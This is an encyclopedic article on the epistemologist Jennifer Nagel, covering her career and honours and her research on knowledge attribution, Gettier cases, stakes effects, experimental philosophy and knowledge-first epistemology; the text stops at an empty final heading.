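# Jennifer Nagel: career, epistemology and work on artificial intelligence

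## Nagel's career, posts and honours

Jennifer Nagel is a professor of philosophy at the University of Toronto. She works in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs justified, and most of her published work is about how people tell who knows what. On her home page, she describes her main research as a study of what people know and believe, and of how they keep track of this in themselves and each other, for instance in conversation. She also mentions a later interest in artificial intelligence.

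People constantly judge who knows something and who doesn't, mostly without noticing. A passenger who wants to know why the train is late asks the guard rather than another passenger. Philosophers use the term "knowledge attribution" for judging or saying that someone knows something. They call the judgement an epistemic intuition if it comes at once, without explicit reasoning. Epistemologists use these intuitions as evidence. When someone proposes a definition of knowledge, someone else looks for a story in which the definition conflicts with intuition.

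### The stopped clock

This treatment has most damaged the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. On this definition, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it.

Suppose a woman sees that a station clock reads ten past three and believes that it is ten past three. She has good reason to, because the clock has kept good time for years. But it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so it is correct only by coincidence when she looks. Her belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers judge that she does not know the time, because she was right by luck.

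Stories like this are called Gettier cases, after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, who published two of them in 1963. They started a long search for what knowledge requires beyond justified true belief. Some philosophers required that the belief rest on no false assumption (the woman assumes that the clock is running). Others required that the fact itself cause the belief, or that the belief come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Critics answered each proposal with new counterexamples. In her writing on these cases, Nagel instead asks what goes on in the mind of a reader who refuses to say that the woman knows, and whether that refusal deserves any trust.

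### From Kant to psychology

According to the CV on her website, Nagel received a BA in philosophy from Toronto in 1990 and a PhD from the University of Pittsburgh in 2000. An earlier version, Nagel's *CV* (2025), also lists an MA from Pittsburgh in 1994.

Nagel's dissertation, *The Role of Necessity in Empirical Knowledge* (2000), belongs to the tradition of Immanuel Kant. In the abstract, Nagel argues that anyone who learns ordinary facts from experience must already know some truths that could not have been otherwise. Many epistemologists denied this, and some doubted that there is any knowledge of necessity at all. Nagel's argument is that to learn from experience, a person has to recognise perceptions as perceptions of an objective world, whose objects can exist when nobody perceives them, and that this requires a grasp of certain principles about how perception works. A person could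 not have learned those principles from experience, partly because they are needed to tell experience apart from dreaming or imagining. The abstract contains no experimental psychology, but it is already about what people must be able to recognise to know anything.

Nagel went to the University of New Mexico as a visiting lecturer in 1998, became an assistant professor there in 1999, and moved to the University of Toronto in 2000. She became an associate professor there in 2007 and a full professor in July 2018, and was associate chair of the graduate department from 2013 to 2016. Her post is at the University of Toronto Mississauga, a campus west of the city, where she has been acting chair of philosophy since 1 July 2026.

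Nagel's papers and talks turned towards the psychology of judgements about knowledge after 2005. Until then, the talks had titles such as "Broadly Kantian Epistemology and the Limits of Mind-Independence". "Epistemic Intuitions" appeared in the journal *Philosophy Compass* in 2007, and Nagel followed it in 2008 with a paper on the psychology of how people judge knowledge when more is at stake. In May 2008 Nagel ran a workshop on whether people in different cultures judge knowledge alike. In 2013 Nagel published two articles with Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar in the psychology journal *Cognition*.

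Nagel's first grant from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, $38,220 for 2009 to 2012, was for work on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The council gave her $104,920 in 2012 for "Intuitive Knowledge Ascription" and $127,250 in 2017 for "Knowledge first, then belief". Its current grant to her, which runs to March 2029, is for work on artificial neural networks.

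Nagel is also interested in the history of epistemology, in the West back to Plato and in the Classical Indian and Tibetan traditions, according to the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy's *Jennifer Nagel* profile. In 2019 she organised a workshop on Indian epistemology that focused on the medieval logician Gangesa.

### The 2014 book and the videos

Nagel's only book so far is *Knowledge: A Very Short Introduction*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014 in its series for general readers. It covers scepticism (doubt about whether people know what they think they know), the debate between rationalists and empiricists, attempts to define knowledge, testimony, and whether the standards for knowing shift with the situation. The last chapter discusses the natural ability to recognise knowledge in others, the starting point of Nagel's own research. The book has been translated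 into Arabic (2019), Romanian (2020), Mongolian (2021), Chinese (2022), Turkish (2023) and Polish (2025). A second book, *Recognizing Knowledge*, is forthcoming from the same press.

In 2016 Nagel covered much the same ground in a series of short online videos on the theory of knowledge for Wireless Philosophy, whose videos also run on the teaching site Khan Academy. The *Jennifer Nagel* page there lists them by title. The series begins with scepticism and several replies to it, moves on to the Gettier problem and philosophers' attempts to solve it, and reaches knowledge-first epistemology by its ninth part. This is the programme of the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson, who treats knowledge as basic rather than as belief plus other conditions. A second series, from 2021, is about social cognition, or how people make sense of one another. Two of its episodes deal with mindreading, psychologists'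 ordinary word for attributing mental states to others.

### Presidencies, lectures and journals

Nagel was the elected president of the Central Division of the American Philosophical Association (APA) in 2018–19 and of the Canadian Philosophical Association in 2021–22. The APA is the main association of academic philosophers in the United States, and each of its three divisions has its own president and meetings.

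The invitations to give named lectures bunch together in the years after 2018.

| Year | Lecture | Place | Nagel's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Frege Lectures | University of Tartu, Estonia | Epistemic Interaction |
| 2022 | Ryle Lectures | Trent University, Ontario | New Frontiers in Social Cognition |
| 2023 | Sosa Lecture | APA Central Division, Denver | Seeking Safety in Knowledge |
| 2023 | John Locke Lectures | University of Oxford | Recognizing Knowledge: Intuitive and Reflective Epistemology |
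| 2026 | Romanell Lecture | APA Central Division, Chicago | Natural and Mechanical Conversations |

The Locke Lectures are probably the best known of the five. Nagel gave them in May and June 2023, and the forthcoming book shares their title. The Frege Lectures were also a full series, with six talks over three days. The other two awards come from the APA. The Sosa Lecture is a prize lecture in epistemology named after the epistemologist Ernest Sosa. The Romanell Lecture is on philosophical naturalism, roughly the view that philosophy should treat human beings and their minds as part of the natural world that the sciences study. The APA chose Nagel for it as one of its 2024 prizes, according to the University of Toronto Department of Philosophy's *Jennifer Nagel to Give 2026 Patrick Romanell Lecture* (2025). The theme suits Nagel, who draws on experiments on children and studies of conversation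 to learn about knowledge. Nagel's lecture was about conversation with language models.

Nagel's article defending the use of intuitions about cases is on the 2012 list of the *Philosophers' Annual*, a yearly selection of the ten best articles in philosophy.

Nagel has been the epistemology editor at *Ergo*, an open-access journal, since 2013. She joined the editorial board of *Oxford Studies in Epistemology* in 2014 and that of *Mind*, one of the oldest philosophy journals in English, in 2015.

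### The Schwartz Reisman Institute and the turn towards AI

The first clear sign of AI in Nagel's record is a workshop she organised in December 2018 on mental state attribution, her usual topic. She invited researchers in artificial intelligence to contribute alongside neuroscientists, developmental psychologists, linguists and philosophers.

On 26 March 2020, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society named Nagel one of its first eight research leads, as the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2020) reported. She and Denis Walsh came from philosophy, and the other six from law, engineering, computer science and political science. The institute is a research centre at the University of Toronto, set up in 2019 with a gift from the Canadian entrepreneurs Gerry Schwartz and Heather Reisman. According to its *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021), its purpose is to help ensure that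 AI and other advanced technologies benefit everyone, and it devoted its first five years to AI.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *research leadership team* announcement describes the group as the institute's "core intellectual leadership" and gives it the job of drawing up a research agenda across the sciences and humanities. Judging by the strategic plan, the leads began by meeting regularly for several months to explain how the problems of AI looked from their own fields, and they became used to translating their jargon for one another. The institute then appointed a wider circle of faculty affiliates and started a weekly seminar. These activities put Nagel, an epistemologist, in regular conversation with people who build AI systems, though they did not make her a builder of such systems or a writer of AI policy.

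Nagel dates her post as a research lead at the Schwartz Reisman Institute to 2020–21. In June 2022 the institute's *Speakers* page for its annual conference listed her as a faculty affiliate, a looser tie open to Toronto academics whose research fits the institute's mission. Its *who we are* page, with text from about 2024, names the research leads and faculty affiliates, but not Nagel. She is also missing from the research leads for 2025–26 in the institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI's mission forward with new projects*. The institute still has a profile page for her, *Jennifer Nagel*, but it gives only her university post and research. Her 2026 CV shows no current role at the institute, though that proves little because it also omits the 2022 affiliation. The safest description is former research lead.

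Nagel's lecture topics changed during her year at the institute. Between March and June 2021 she gave four remote talks on neural networks and knowledge attribution, to audiences in Los Angeles, Glasgow, Oxford and Australia. Two were titled "Intuitive Knowledge Attribution: Lessons from Deep Learning". Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, and the word "lessons" suggests that she was using these networks to help answer a question about people.

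Nagel also contributed to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's 2022 conference. The only available account of her contribution is the institute's report *AI provides new insights into social learning*, by Aida Ramezani, a doctoral student in computer science. Nagel pointed out that social learning, which means learning from others by watching them, copying them or being told, is not always better than learning alone. Meerkats in the Kalahari warn one another of predators, while the yellow mongoose, a very similar animal, forages alone in the same desert, and the two methods seem to work about equally well. Learning from others makes an enormous difference for humans, though, and it is hard to find out how this came about because fossils record changes in anatomy far better than new ways of thinking.

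Among living primates, species that live in larger groups tend to have greater cognitive capacity, but it is unclear whether rich social life produces the capacity or the other way round. Nobody can settle this by experiment, because it would mean changing the group sizes and mental powers of people or animals. Nagel suggested studying the question in software, with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Several programs act in a shared simulated world and adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, and a researcher can change the number of programs and the capacity of each one separately. Such models might also show how people choose whom to learn from. Young children, for example, pick up new words more readily from someone who has named familiar things correctly than from someone who has named them wrongly. Nagel thought that human beings may be "too steeped in our own social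 learning and natural language" to work out the mechanism from the inside.

The other speaker, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain, had models of roughly this kind. In one, programs searched a grid for apples and earned an extra reward when they influenced what the others did. They began to share useful information, such as where the apples were. This is some evidence that simple incentives can produce communication in a simulation, but it doesn't answer the question about primates, since Ramezani reports no experiment that varied group size and capacity independently. Nagel proposed a method in the session, but Ramezani reports no results of hers from it.

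From then on, AI appears in more parts of Nagel's CV. She sat on a dean's committee on generative AI in 2023–24 and has supervised independent courses on AI ethics and on generative AI. The neural-network grant began in April 2024. At the end of April 2025, she still listed her main research areas as epistemology and philosophy of mind, but she added the philosophy of artificial intelligence in the 2026 version. Five of the seven talks she dates between October 2025 and July 2026 have conversations with machines or AI in the title.

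## Why judgements about knowledge shift, and whether to trust them

A man remembers parking his car in a lot an hour ago. Does he know that his car is in the lot? It seems natural to say yes. Now suppose someone mentions that thieves steal many cars every day and could have stolen his in the past hour. It then seems natural to say that he doesn't know, although the car hasn't moved and he remembers parking it just as well as before.

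The case comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. The puzzle it belongs to is called the Harman-Vogel paradox because Gilbert Harman had found the same pattern in judgements about lotteries. The driver seems to know that the car is in the lot, and he can see that if it is there, nobody has driven it away. So he should be able to come to know, by deduction, that nobody has driven it away. Yet few people want to say that he knows this.

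Higher stakes seem to have a similar effect. In *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of changing stakes* (2008), Nagel describes two neighbours, Lo and Hi, who wonder on a Friday whether the bank will be open on Saturday. Their only information is that each remembers a recent Saturday visit. Lo's errand can wait a week, but Hi will lose his home if he doesn't deposit his paycheck before Monday. Nagel writes that most epistemologists find it easier to say that Lo knows the bank will be open than that Hi does.

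### Two theories that change what knowledge is

Contextualists such as Keith DeRose, who devised the original bank case, hold that "knows" refers to different things in different conversations. On this view, when readers learn about Hi's mortgage, their standard for using the word rises, and by that standard Hi doesn't know. Someone who says "the driver knows where his car is" before anyone mentions theft and someone who says "he doesn't know" afterwards can both be right.

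Jason Stanley defends an interest-relative view, on which "knows" always means the same thing, but whether a person knows something depends partly on what that person has to lose. Hi has more to lose than Lo, so Hi needs more evidence to know the same thing, no matter who is talking about him.

Nagel defends the older position, which philosophers call intellectualist invariantism. It holds that the word "know" has one meaning and that knowledge depends only on things that bear on getting the truth, such as evidence, confidence and reliable thinking. Others who held this position had usually dismissed the shifting judgements as bias or confusion. In 2008 Nagel argued that people have a good reason to judge Lo and Hi differently, because people in Lo's situation think differently from people in Hi's.

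### Stakes and making up one's mind

Psychologists have found that people with more at stake usually search for more information and weigh it more carefully, which tends to make them more accurate but slower to settle on an answer. Nagel explains the difference using the psychologist Arie Kruglanski's concept of "need for closure", the pressure to have some answer or other. She compares it to a thermostat that sets the point at which fluid thinking freezes into belief. Time pressure, noise and boredom raise the need for closure, and fear of being wrong lowers it.

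In one experiment she cites, participants tried to identify digits flashed very briefly on a screen, and could repeat the flash as often as they liked. The higher their need for closure, the sooner they stopped looking and the more confident they were.

Hi is terrified of being wrong, so readers expect him to still be weighing the evidence when Lo has already made up his mind. Traditional theories all hold that someone who hasn't settled on a belief doesn't know. So the stakes affect whether Hi knows, but only by changing what he believes. Kent Bach had already suggested that people in high-stakes cases might not be confident enough to know.

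If Nagel is right, time pressure should change the verdict even when the stakes stay high. She takes a test case from Jonathan Schaffer. Sam urgently needs to deposit a check and is about to confirm the bank's hours when he remembers that he has only a moment to buy his wife a present. He buys the present without confirming the hours. Schaffer is inclined to say that Sam knows the bank will be open. This counts against Stanley, since Sam has as much at stake as the person in the ordinary high-stakes case. However, the evidence is limited to one philosopher's tentative judgement about a rather contrived story.

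An obvious reply to Nagel is to stipulate that Hi is just as confident as Lo. Nagel answers with an example about twin doctors. Mack is late and has one more patient's file to clear. He makes a diagnosis on which a life depends, then rushes out. Jack reads the same file calmly as a practice test and reaches the same diagnosis with the same confidence. It is easier to say that Jack knows than that Mack does. But Mack was hurrying, and hurried people make more mistakes. He might have reached another diagnosis if the lab reports had been stacked in a different order. Likewise, if Hi is completely confident on such thin evidence despite the danger, readers suspect haste or wishful thinking.

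Defenders of the interest-relative view need an example of two people who differ only in their stakes, not in confidence or care, where only one of them clearly seems to know. Nagel reports that she could not construct such an example. She also considers a pathologist who doesn't realise that an anonymous tissue sample comes from a loved one. The stakes for him are enormous, but she doesn't think he has to do anything more to know the diagnosis.

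In the abstract of *Epistemic Anxiety and Adaptive Invariantism* (2010), Nagel generalises the argument. People expect anyone, whatever the stakes, to weigh the effort of gathering more evidence against the value of being more accurate. Accuracy matters more to Hi, so readers expect him to keep looking and accept that Lo can stop, though they hold both men to the same standard. Nagel calls the pull towards looking further "epistemic anxiety".

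Chandra Sripada and Stanley object that Nagel's treatment of confident high-stakes thinkers is either implausible or makes knowledge depend on practical interests after all. The objection has some force, because if Hi's belief counts as careless only because he had so much to lose, the stakes still help determine whether he knows. Nagel's answer works better for Mack, whose haste would make anyone less accurate, than for someone who thinks exactly as Lo does, and just as accurately, but ought to have been more worried.

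It is also unclear how far ordinary people share the intuition about stakes. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) point out that Nagel presupposes this intuition. Jackson's *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?* reports that stakes make little or no difference when experimenters fix a character's evidence and ask whether the character knows. Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, did find an effect by testing whether people take back a claim to knowledge when the stakes go up. More of them did, whether the claim was about themselves or about others. If the effect did not exist, Nagel would have less to explain, but Stanley would lose some of his main evidence.

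### When only the judge has the doubt

The parked car case needs a different explanation, because only the reader has heard about thieves. The driver's belief is as settled as it ever was.

Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne attributed these shifts to the availability heuristic, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind. Nagel rejects this explanation in the abstract of *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of thinking about error* (2010). *The Psychological Context of Contextualism* (2016), by Nagel and Smith, gives the reasons. Discussing something that is hard to imagine makes it seem less likely, and many of the possibilities philosophers raise are quite odd. The heuristic also has less effect on people who know about it, yet philosophers who know about it still feel the pull of these doubts in the seminar room.

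In 2010 Nagel instead proposed that the shift comes from epistemic egocentrism, the tendency to project one's own state of mind onto people who know less, even when warned against it. On this account, a reader who is thinking about car thieves unconsciously treats the driver as thinking about them too. A driver who worried about theft but didn't check on his car would be careless, so the reader denies that he knows where it is.

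Joshua Alexander, Chad Gonnerman and John Waterman tested this. If readers already imagine that the driver shares their worry, telling them that he does should make little difference, and the study found no statistically significant difference. Participants who thought the character shared their concerns were also more likely to deny knowledge, but the correlation was modest. Nagel and Smith think it is a worse problem that people generally call such beliefs justified, because readers who thought the driver careless should also call his belief unjustified.

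They prefer an account that Nagel published in 2011. People handle familiar questions quickly and automatically, but hypothetical possibilities and negations ("nobody has stolen it") require slower, conscious thought. Once a reader starts thinking consciously about theft, the possibility stays in working memory, and the reader wants evidence against it before settling the question. The reader then holds the driver to that higher threshold, without supposing that the driver is worried. This explains why his belief still seems justified, since he had no reason to go and look.

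The difference between the two accounts matters for the main objection to Nagel's approach. In *Knowledge, Belief, and Egocentric Bias*, Dimmock imagines John looking at a red table in a shop. His son remarks that a white table under red lights would look the same, and John admits that he doesn't know the table is red. His wife Alice is standing nearby and hasn't heard any of this. John says that Alice doesn't know either, and most people find that natural. But Alice has no doubts, so lost belief can't explain why she seems not to know. Such an explanation also implies that John would have known if his son had kept quiet, which sounds strange to say. Nagel had used egocentrism to explain cases like Alice's, but Dimmock argues from research on children and adults that the bias is not suited to explaining them.

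The 2011 account seems to work better. Anyone who has the red lights in mind will demand evidence about them from Alice, and from John as he would have been, whatever they imagine those people to be thinking. The drawback is that John is then wrong about Alice, and so is everyone who agrees with him. A contextualist doesn't have to say that ordinary speakers regularly make this mistake. Nagel and Smith concede that a contextualist could adopt their psychology and say that effortful thinking puts speakers in a context with a higher standard. They reply that if the psychology explains the judgements either way, the contextualist has to show why "knows" also needs a more complicated meaning.

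In "Losing Knowledge by Thinking about Thinking" (2021), Nagel considers people who, unlike Alice, do hear the doubt. Philosophers often say that misleading evidence can defeat even excellent grounds for a belief. For example, a woman sees a red table in good light, but someone gives her reason to distrust the lighting, and it becomes unreasonable for her to go on believing her eyes. In the paper's abstract, Nagel argues that the doubt changes what the woman's belief is based on, rather than exposing a weakness in her original grounds. She had been relying on perception, and she now relies on conscious reasoning about whether conditions are good for perception, which may not be enough for knowledge. On this view, she loses her knowledge even though her original grounds were sound. Nagel thinks this opens a way to defend infallibilism, the view that the basis of knowledge must guarantee truth.

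### The challenge from experimental philosophy

These arguments all rely on intuitions about cases as evidence. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich questioned that practice in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*. They told American students about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years. Bob therefore thinks that Jill drives an American car. He is unaware that her Buick has been stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. This is a Gettier case, like the stopped clock. Only 26% of students with a Western background said that Bob really knows, compared with 56% of those with an East Asian background and 61% of those with a background in the Indian subcontinent. If the reaction depends on upbringing, philosophers who rely on it may be studying their own culture rather than knowledge.

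Nagel answered in *Intuitions and Experiments* (2012). According to its abstract, epistemic intuitions come from people's ordinary mindreading ability. That ability is fallible, but so is eyesight, and people don't stop relying on sight because of visual illusions. She also presents evidence that neither ethnicity nor gender affects these intuitions. She argues that an experimental philosopher who trusts ordinary observation has no good reason to distrust epistemic intuitions.

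Stich replied that mindreading may itself vary between cultures. In her 2013 response, Nagel maintained that existing research on such variation favours her view. The comparison with eyesight is still imperfect, because people can check a visual illusion with a ruler, but it is hard to say what they could use to check an intuition about knowledge.

Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar published their own experiment in *Cognition* in 2013, as *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*. They gave undergraduates without philosophical training a wide range of Gettier cases, along with matched stories about ordinary true beliefs. They also included "sceptical pressure" cases, which mention a possible error that hasn't occurred. In one, someone glances at a working clock, and the story mentions that clocks are sometimes broken. Participants rated the beliefs in the Gettier and sceptical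 pressure cases as justified, but were significantly less likely to call them knowledge than the beliefs in the ordinary stories. The answers did not vary with ethnicity or gender.

Mikkel Gerken gives some of Nagel's figures in *On the Cognitive Bases of Knowledge Ascriptions*. Across eight ordinary stories, an average of 72% of participants said that the character knew, so more than a quarter did not say this even when the story was ordinary. The average fell to 39.8% across eight similar stories that mentioned a possible error, or 33.9% without one outlying story.

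Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had reported quite different results in the same journal in 2012. In one of their stories, Peter leaves his watch on a table, and while he showers, a burglar steals it and leaves an identical one. Peter still believes that there is a watch on the table, and he is right by luck. Most participants said that he knows there is. Starmans and Friedman concluded that ordinary people's idea of knowledge is close to justified true belief. In their view, people deny knowledge in Gettier cases only when the evidence is "apparent", as when a convincing fake misleads someone. Peter's evidence was "authentic", because he really had put a watch there.

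In 2013 the two teams answered each other in print. Starmans and Friedman said that Nagel's team had asked its questions in a way that pushed people towards denying knowledge, had misunderstood the distinction between apparent and authentic evidence, and had used stories that lacked the structure of most Gettier cases. Nagel, San Juan and Mar replied that their argument held even when the distinction was spelled out more sharply. Both teams found some Gettier cases in which ordinary people deny knowledge, so the dispute is over how many kinds there are.

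The cultural difference that Weinberg and colleagues reported has not held up. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the study of Jill's car and found no such difference, and Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to replicate the original results. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, in four languages. In *Gettier Across Cultures* they reported that all four groups judged some justified true beliefs not to be knowledge, and they suggested that an innate core of ideas about knowledge might be responsible. Stich's involvement is striking because he had helped to start the dispute.

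But agreement between cultures doesn't show that an intuition is correct. Nagel acknowledges a similar difficulty in *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases*, a chapter from 2012. She treats the Gettier intuition as a real discovery about knowledge and the sceptical one as an illusion, but finds deep similarities in their causes, so she needs some way to tell them apart. One difference is that something has actually gone wrong in the Gettier case, where the station clock has stopped, whereas in the sceptical case nobody has stolen the driver's car.

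### The Locke Lectures and *Recognizing Knowledge*

Nagel returned to the problem in lectures at Oxford in 2023. The University of Oxford's *John Locke Lecture* page (2023) describes people's intuitions about knowledge as "attractively systematic, but often disturbingly paradoxical". In the handout for the first lecture, *The strange divergence between intuitive and reflective knowledge attribution* (2023), Nagel asks whether knowledge is easy to know and gives evidence for both answers.

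Much of the evidence that people easily judge what others know comes from children. They begin to follow other people's gaze well at about nine months. Two-year-olds in different cultures use the verb "know" often and competently. English-speaking children between two and five hear it 17 times in an average conversation and use it in one of every thirty utterances. About a quarter of the world's languages require speakers to mark grammatically how they learned what they are saying, for instance by seeing it or hearing it from someone. Philosophers in India and Tibet also discussed cases like Gettier's many centuries before him.

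The clock experiment supports the other side, and later research found that sceptical intuitions are also robust across cultures. If both patterns are part of human nature, Nagel cannot dismiss the sceptical one as a peculiarity of philosophy seminars.

Nagel borrows a distinction from research on learning to explain how one mind produces both. In model-free learning, an animal acquires habits from what has worked before. In model-based learning, it builds something like a map and uses it to plan. A rat that has explored a maze can pause at a difficult junction and simulate each branch before it moves. In the last lecture, *Knowledge detection and the nature of knowledge*, Nagel suggests that people also have a map of who knows what. They usually consult it without thinking, but they can also reason strategically about whether a speaker really knows something or might be lying. This is useful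 in complicated situations, but people who reason this way can come to look down on someone and imagine themselves superior, even when that person does know.

3:16am's *Why Jennifer Nagel's Knowledge Is Relevant For Educational Thinking* also uses the comparison with maps to show what is odd about sceptical doubt: imagining a roadblock doesn't usually change a person's map of the city, but imagining a possible error does change the map of who knows what.

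Nagel and Smith point out that careful reasoning also produces knowledge, as when someone multiplies two large numbers, and that such reasoning is a series of small intuitive steps. Nagel therefore cannot simply argue in the forthcoming book *Recognizing Knowledge* that people should trust intuition and ignore reflection. Nagel and Smith accept that anyone who explains the parked-car case as they do must still say when a quick judgement is enough for knowledge and when a more careful one is needed.

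## Knowledge before belief, and knowledge shared in conversation

In *Knowledge as a mental state* (2011), which appeared in *Oxford Studies in Epistemology* in 2013, Nagel argues that knowledge is a mental state, like belief, desire and pain. Psychologists who study mindreading already classify it this way, but most philosophers do not. They hold that the only mental part of knowing that the train has left is believing that it has left, and that the rest consists of further conditions, such as the train actually having left.

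### Williamson's claim

Williamson writes in *A State of Mind* that "knowing is a state of mind." He means that it is one in its own right, with no non-mental ingredients.

Philosophers call a mental state factive if a person can be in it only towards something true. Knowing, seeing, remembering, noticing and realising that something is so are factive, while believing, hoping and being sure are not. For example, a person can believe that the train has left when it hasn't, but can't know that it has. Williamson holds that anyone in a factive state towards a truth also knows that truth. On his view, a woman who remembers that she locked the door knows that she locked it, and remembering is one way of knowing. He therefore calls knowledge the most general factive mental state. Some philosophers doubt that emotional states such as regret always involve knowledge.

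Williamson agrees with the traditional view that whoever knows something also believes it, but he explains belief in terms of knowledge, so that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it. Nagel points out that one condition can guarantee another without having it as a component. Being a primate guarantees being a mammal, for example, yet many primates can recognise their own kind without having the concept of a mammal.

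Williamson's best-known example is a burglar who spends hours searching a house for a diamond, at great risk. His persistence makes sense if he knows that the diamond is there. A merely true belief may come from a false report that the diamond is under the bed, and he would then probably leave after looking there. Critics reply that a stubborn belief explains the long search even better. P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen suggest that the burglar has a rational belief of the kind that tends to survive scrutiny. Nagel answers that this suggestion is hard to understand except as a rough description of knowledge.

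The critics have a stronger example, in which knowledge seems to make no difference to what someone does. Janet has just put her phone in her bag and wants to make a call. In one version the phone is still there, and in the other a pickpocket has silently taken it. She reaches into the bag either way, so it seems simpler to explain both actions by her belief that the phone is there. It also seems odd that a thief could change her state of mind without affecting anything in her head.

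Nagel compares this sense of oddness to a common illusion about moving objects. People feel that a thrown ball carries a force inside it, although its path also depends on gravity, and they take gravity into account when they catch it. In the same way, people may feel that knowledge is inside someone's head while judging what that person knows from their relation to the surroundings. This weakens the objection that mental states must be local. But gravity affects the ball at every moment, whereas the theft makes no difference to Janet until she reaches for what was stolen. The two Janets behave differently only over a longer period, as one makes her call and the other rummages.

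### Evidence from children and apes

Nagel argues that children understand knowledge before belief, which they shouldn't if people recognised knowledge by first recognising a belief and then checking it. In more than 200,000 spontaneous utterances by English-speaking children up to the age of six, "know" was the main verb in 70% of their claims about what people know or think, and "think" in 26%. Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, also cites a study in which every Mandarin- and Cantonese-speaking child used a verb for knowing that something is so before one for thinking so.

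Word counts alone are weak evidence, because children may pick up "I dunno" as a set phrase. Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner tested understanding more directly in 1986. They showed pairs of children a domino box with dominoes in it and sent one child out of the room. The other child watched someone replace the dominoes with something unexpected. The researchers then asked this child whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it.

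| Age | Correct about knowledge | Correct about belief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |

Josef Perner later objected that the knowledge question may be easier, partly because a child is more likely to guess the right answer. Nagel cites an analysis of many such studies that answers this concern. The three-year-olds did worse than chance on the knowledge question, which fits another finding Nagel reports, that young children overestimate what others know.

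Chimpanzees at first seemed to understand neither knowledge nor belief. They begged as readily from a trainer with a bucket over the head as from one who could see them. They did better when they had to compete for food. Hare, Call and Tomasello let a low-ranking chimpanzee watch someone hide food while a dominant one, in another cage, either watched or didn't. When released with a short head start, the low-ranking chimpanzee preferred food that the dominant one had not seen hidden. When the researchers replaced the dominant chimpanzee with another that had not been watching, the low-ranking one stopped avoiding the food that the first had seen hidden.

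A sceptic can say that the chimpanzee has only learned a rule, such as "a dominant animal goes for food that was recently in its line of sight". Nagel replies that an equally simple rule would let apes predict that a rival who didn't see the food being moved will go to its old location, yet apes repeatedly fail tests of this prediction. If they only learned rules about behaviour, it would be hard to explain why they learned the first rule but not the second.

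In a 2008 experiment, Kaminski, Call and Tomasello separated knowledge from true belief. A chimpanzee and its rival both saw good food go into one of three containers, while a fourth held a poorer snack. The experimenter then lifted out the good food and either put it back or moved it to another container, sometimes with a screen blocking the rival's view. The rival chose first, out of the chimpanzee's sight. A rival that missed the food being moved should pick the wrong container, leaving the good food for the chimpanzee. If the rival only missed the food being lifted and put back, it should still pick correctly, so the chimpanzee should choose the snack.

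Chimpanzees tried for the good food more often when the screen had blocked the rival's view, but it made no difference whether the food had moved or returned to its original place. They treated the rival as ignorant in both cases, whereas six-year-old children told the two cases apart. Laurie Santos found that rhesus monkeys expect a person to reach for an object where that person saw it hidden, but expect nothing in particular if someone takes the object out and puts it back while the person is away. Nagel concludes that true belief without knowledge is as hard for these animals to track as false belief, so the important distinction is between factive and non-factive states rather than between accurate and inaccurate ones.

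### Does belief come first?

The philosopher David Rose argues that belief comes first. Stephen Butterfill makes a more limited objection. In the abstract of *What Does Knowledge Explain?* (2013), he allows that knowledge may be a mental state but denies that Nagel has shown that recognising belief depends on having a concept of knowledge. He thinks she used the developmental evidence selectively and that further findings complicate the picture. He suggests another reason to count knowledge as a mental state, which is that it works together with intention in planning, and philosophers already have arguments that intention is a mental state.

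Experiments on babies are the most obvious difficulty for Nagel's view. Researchers show babies a person who either sees or misses an object's move to a new place, and measure how the babies look at what happens next. Some researchers conclude that babies recognise false belief by six or seven months, long before they can pass the domino test. Others think the babies are only responding to novelty. Great apes, too, sometimes look to where a deceived person is about to search, though they don't seem to use this when competing for food.

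Nagel's 2017 argument is about how anyone, at any age, works out which false belief to attribute to someone, so it doesn't depend on when children first recognise belief. Suppose Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. Sally could in principle believe almost anything about where the ball is, but observers expect her to look in the basket because she knew it was there and didn't see it being moved. On this account, people work out what she believes by starting from what she knew.

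This reply works for cases like Sally's, but psychologists design those tests so that the person first sees where the object is. False beliefs that come from lies or wishful thinking need not begin as knowledge of the same thing. Nagel could still say that an observer who expects a lie to succeed is thinking about how people ordinarily learn from being told, though belief would then depend on knowledge more loosely than it does in the standard tests.

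Jonathan Phillips and Aaron Norby also want psychologists to pay less attention to false belief. In the abstract of *Factive theory of mind* (2019), they propose that the core of mindreading is keeping track of another's understanding of the world separately from one's own, and offer a "diverse-knowledge task" to test for it. Pierre Jacob discusses their proposal in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* and questions whether psychologists should follow Williamson's programme.

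Nagel acknowledges that even if people naturally treat knowledge as a mental state, they could be wrong. She answers that good predictions are a reason to trust a theory, and that people predict one another well by tracking what others know. Bricker argues similarly in the abstract of *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* (2021), citing neuroscientific findings that the brain often treats knowledge as a mental state. But as Nagel's own comparison shows, people also predict thrown balls well while misunderstanding what moves them. Good predictions show that knowledge attribution tracks something useful, which a defender of belief can accept.

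### Mindreading in conversation

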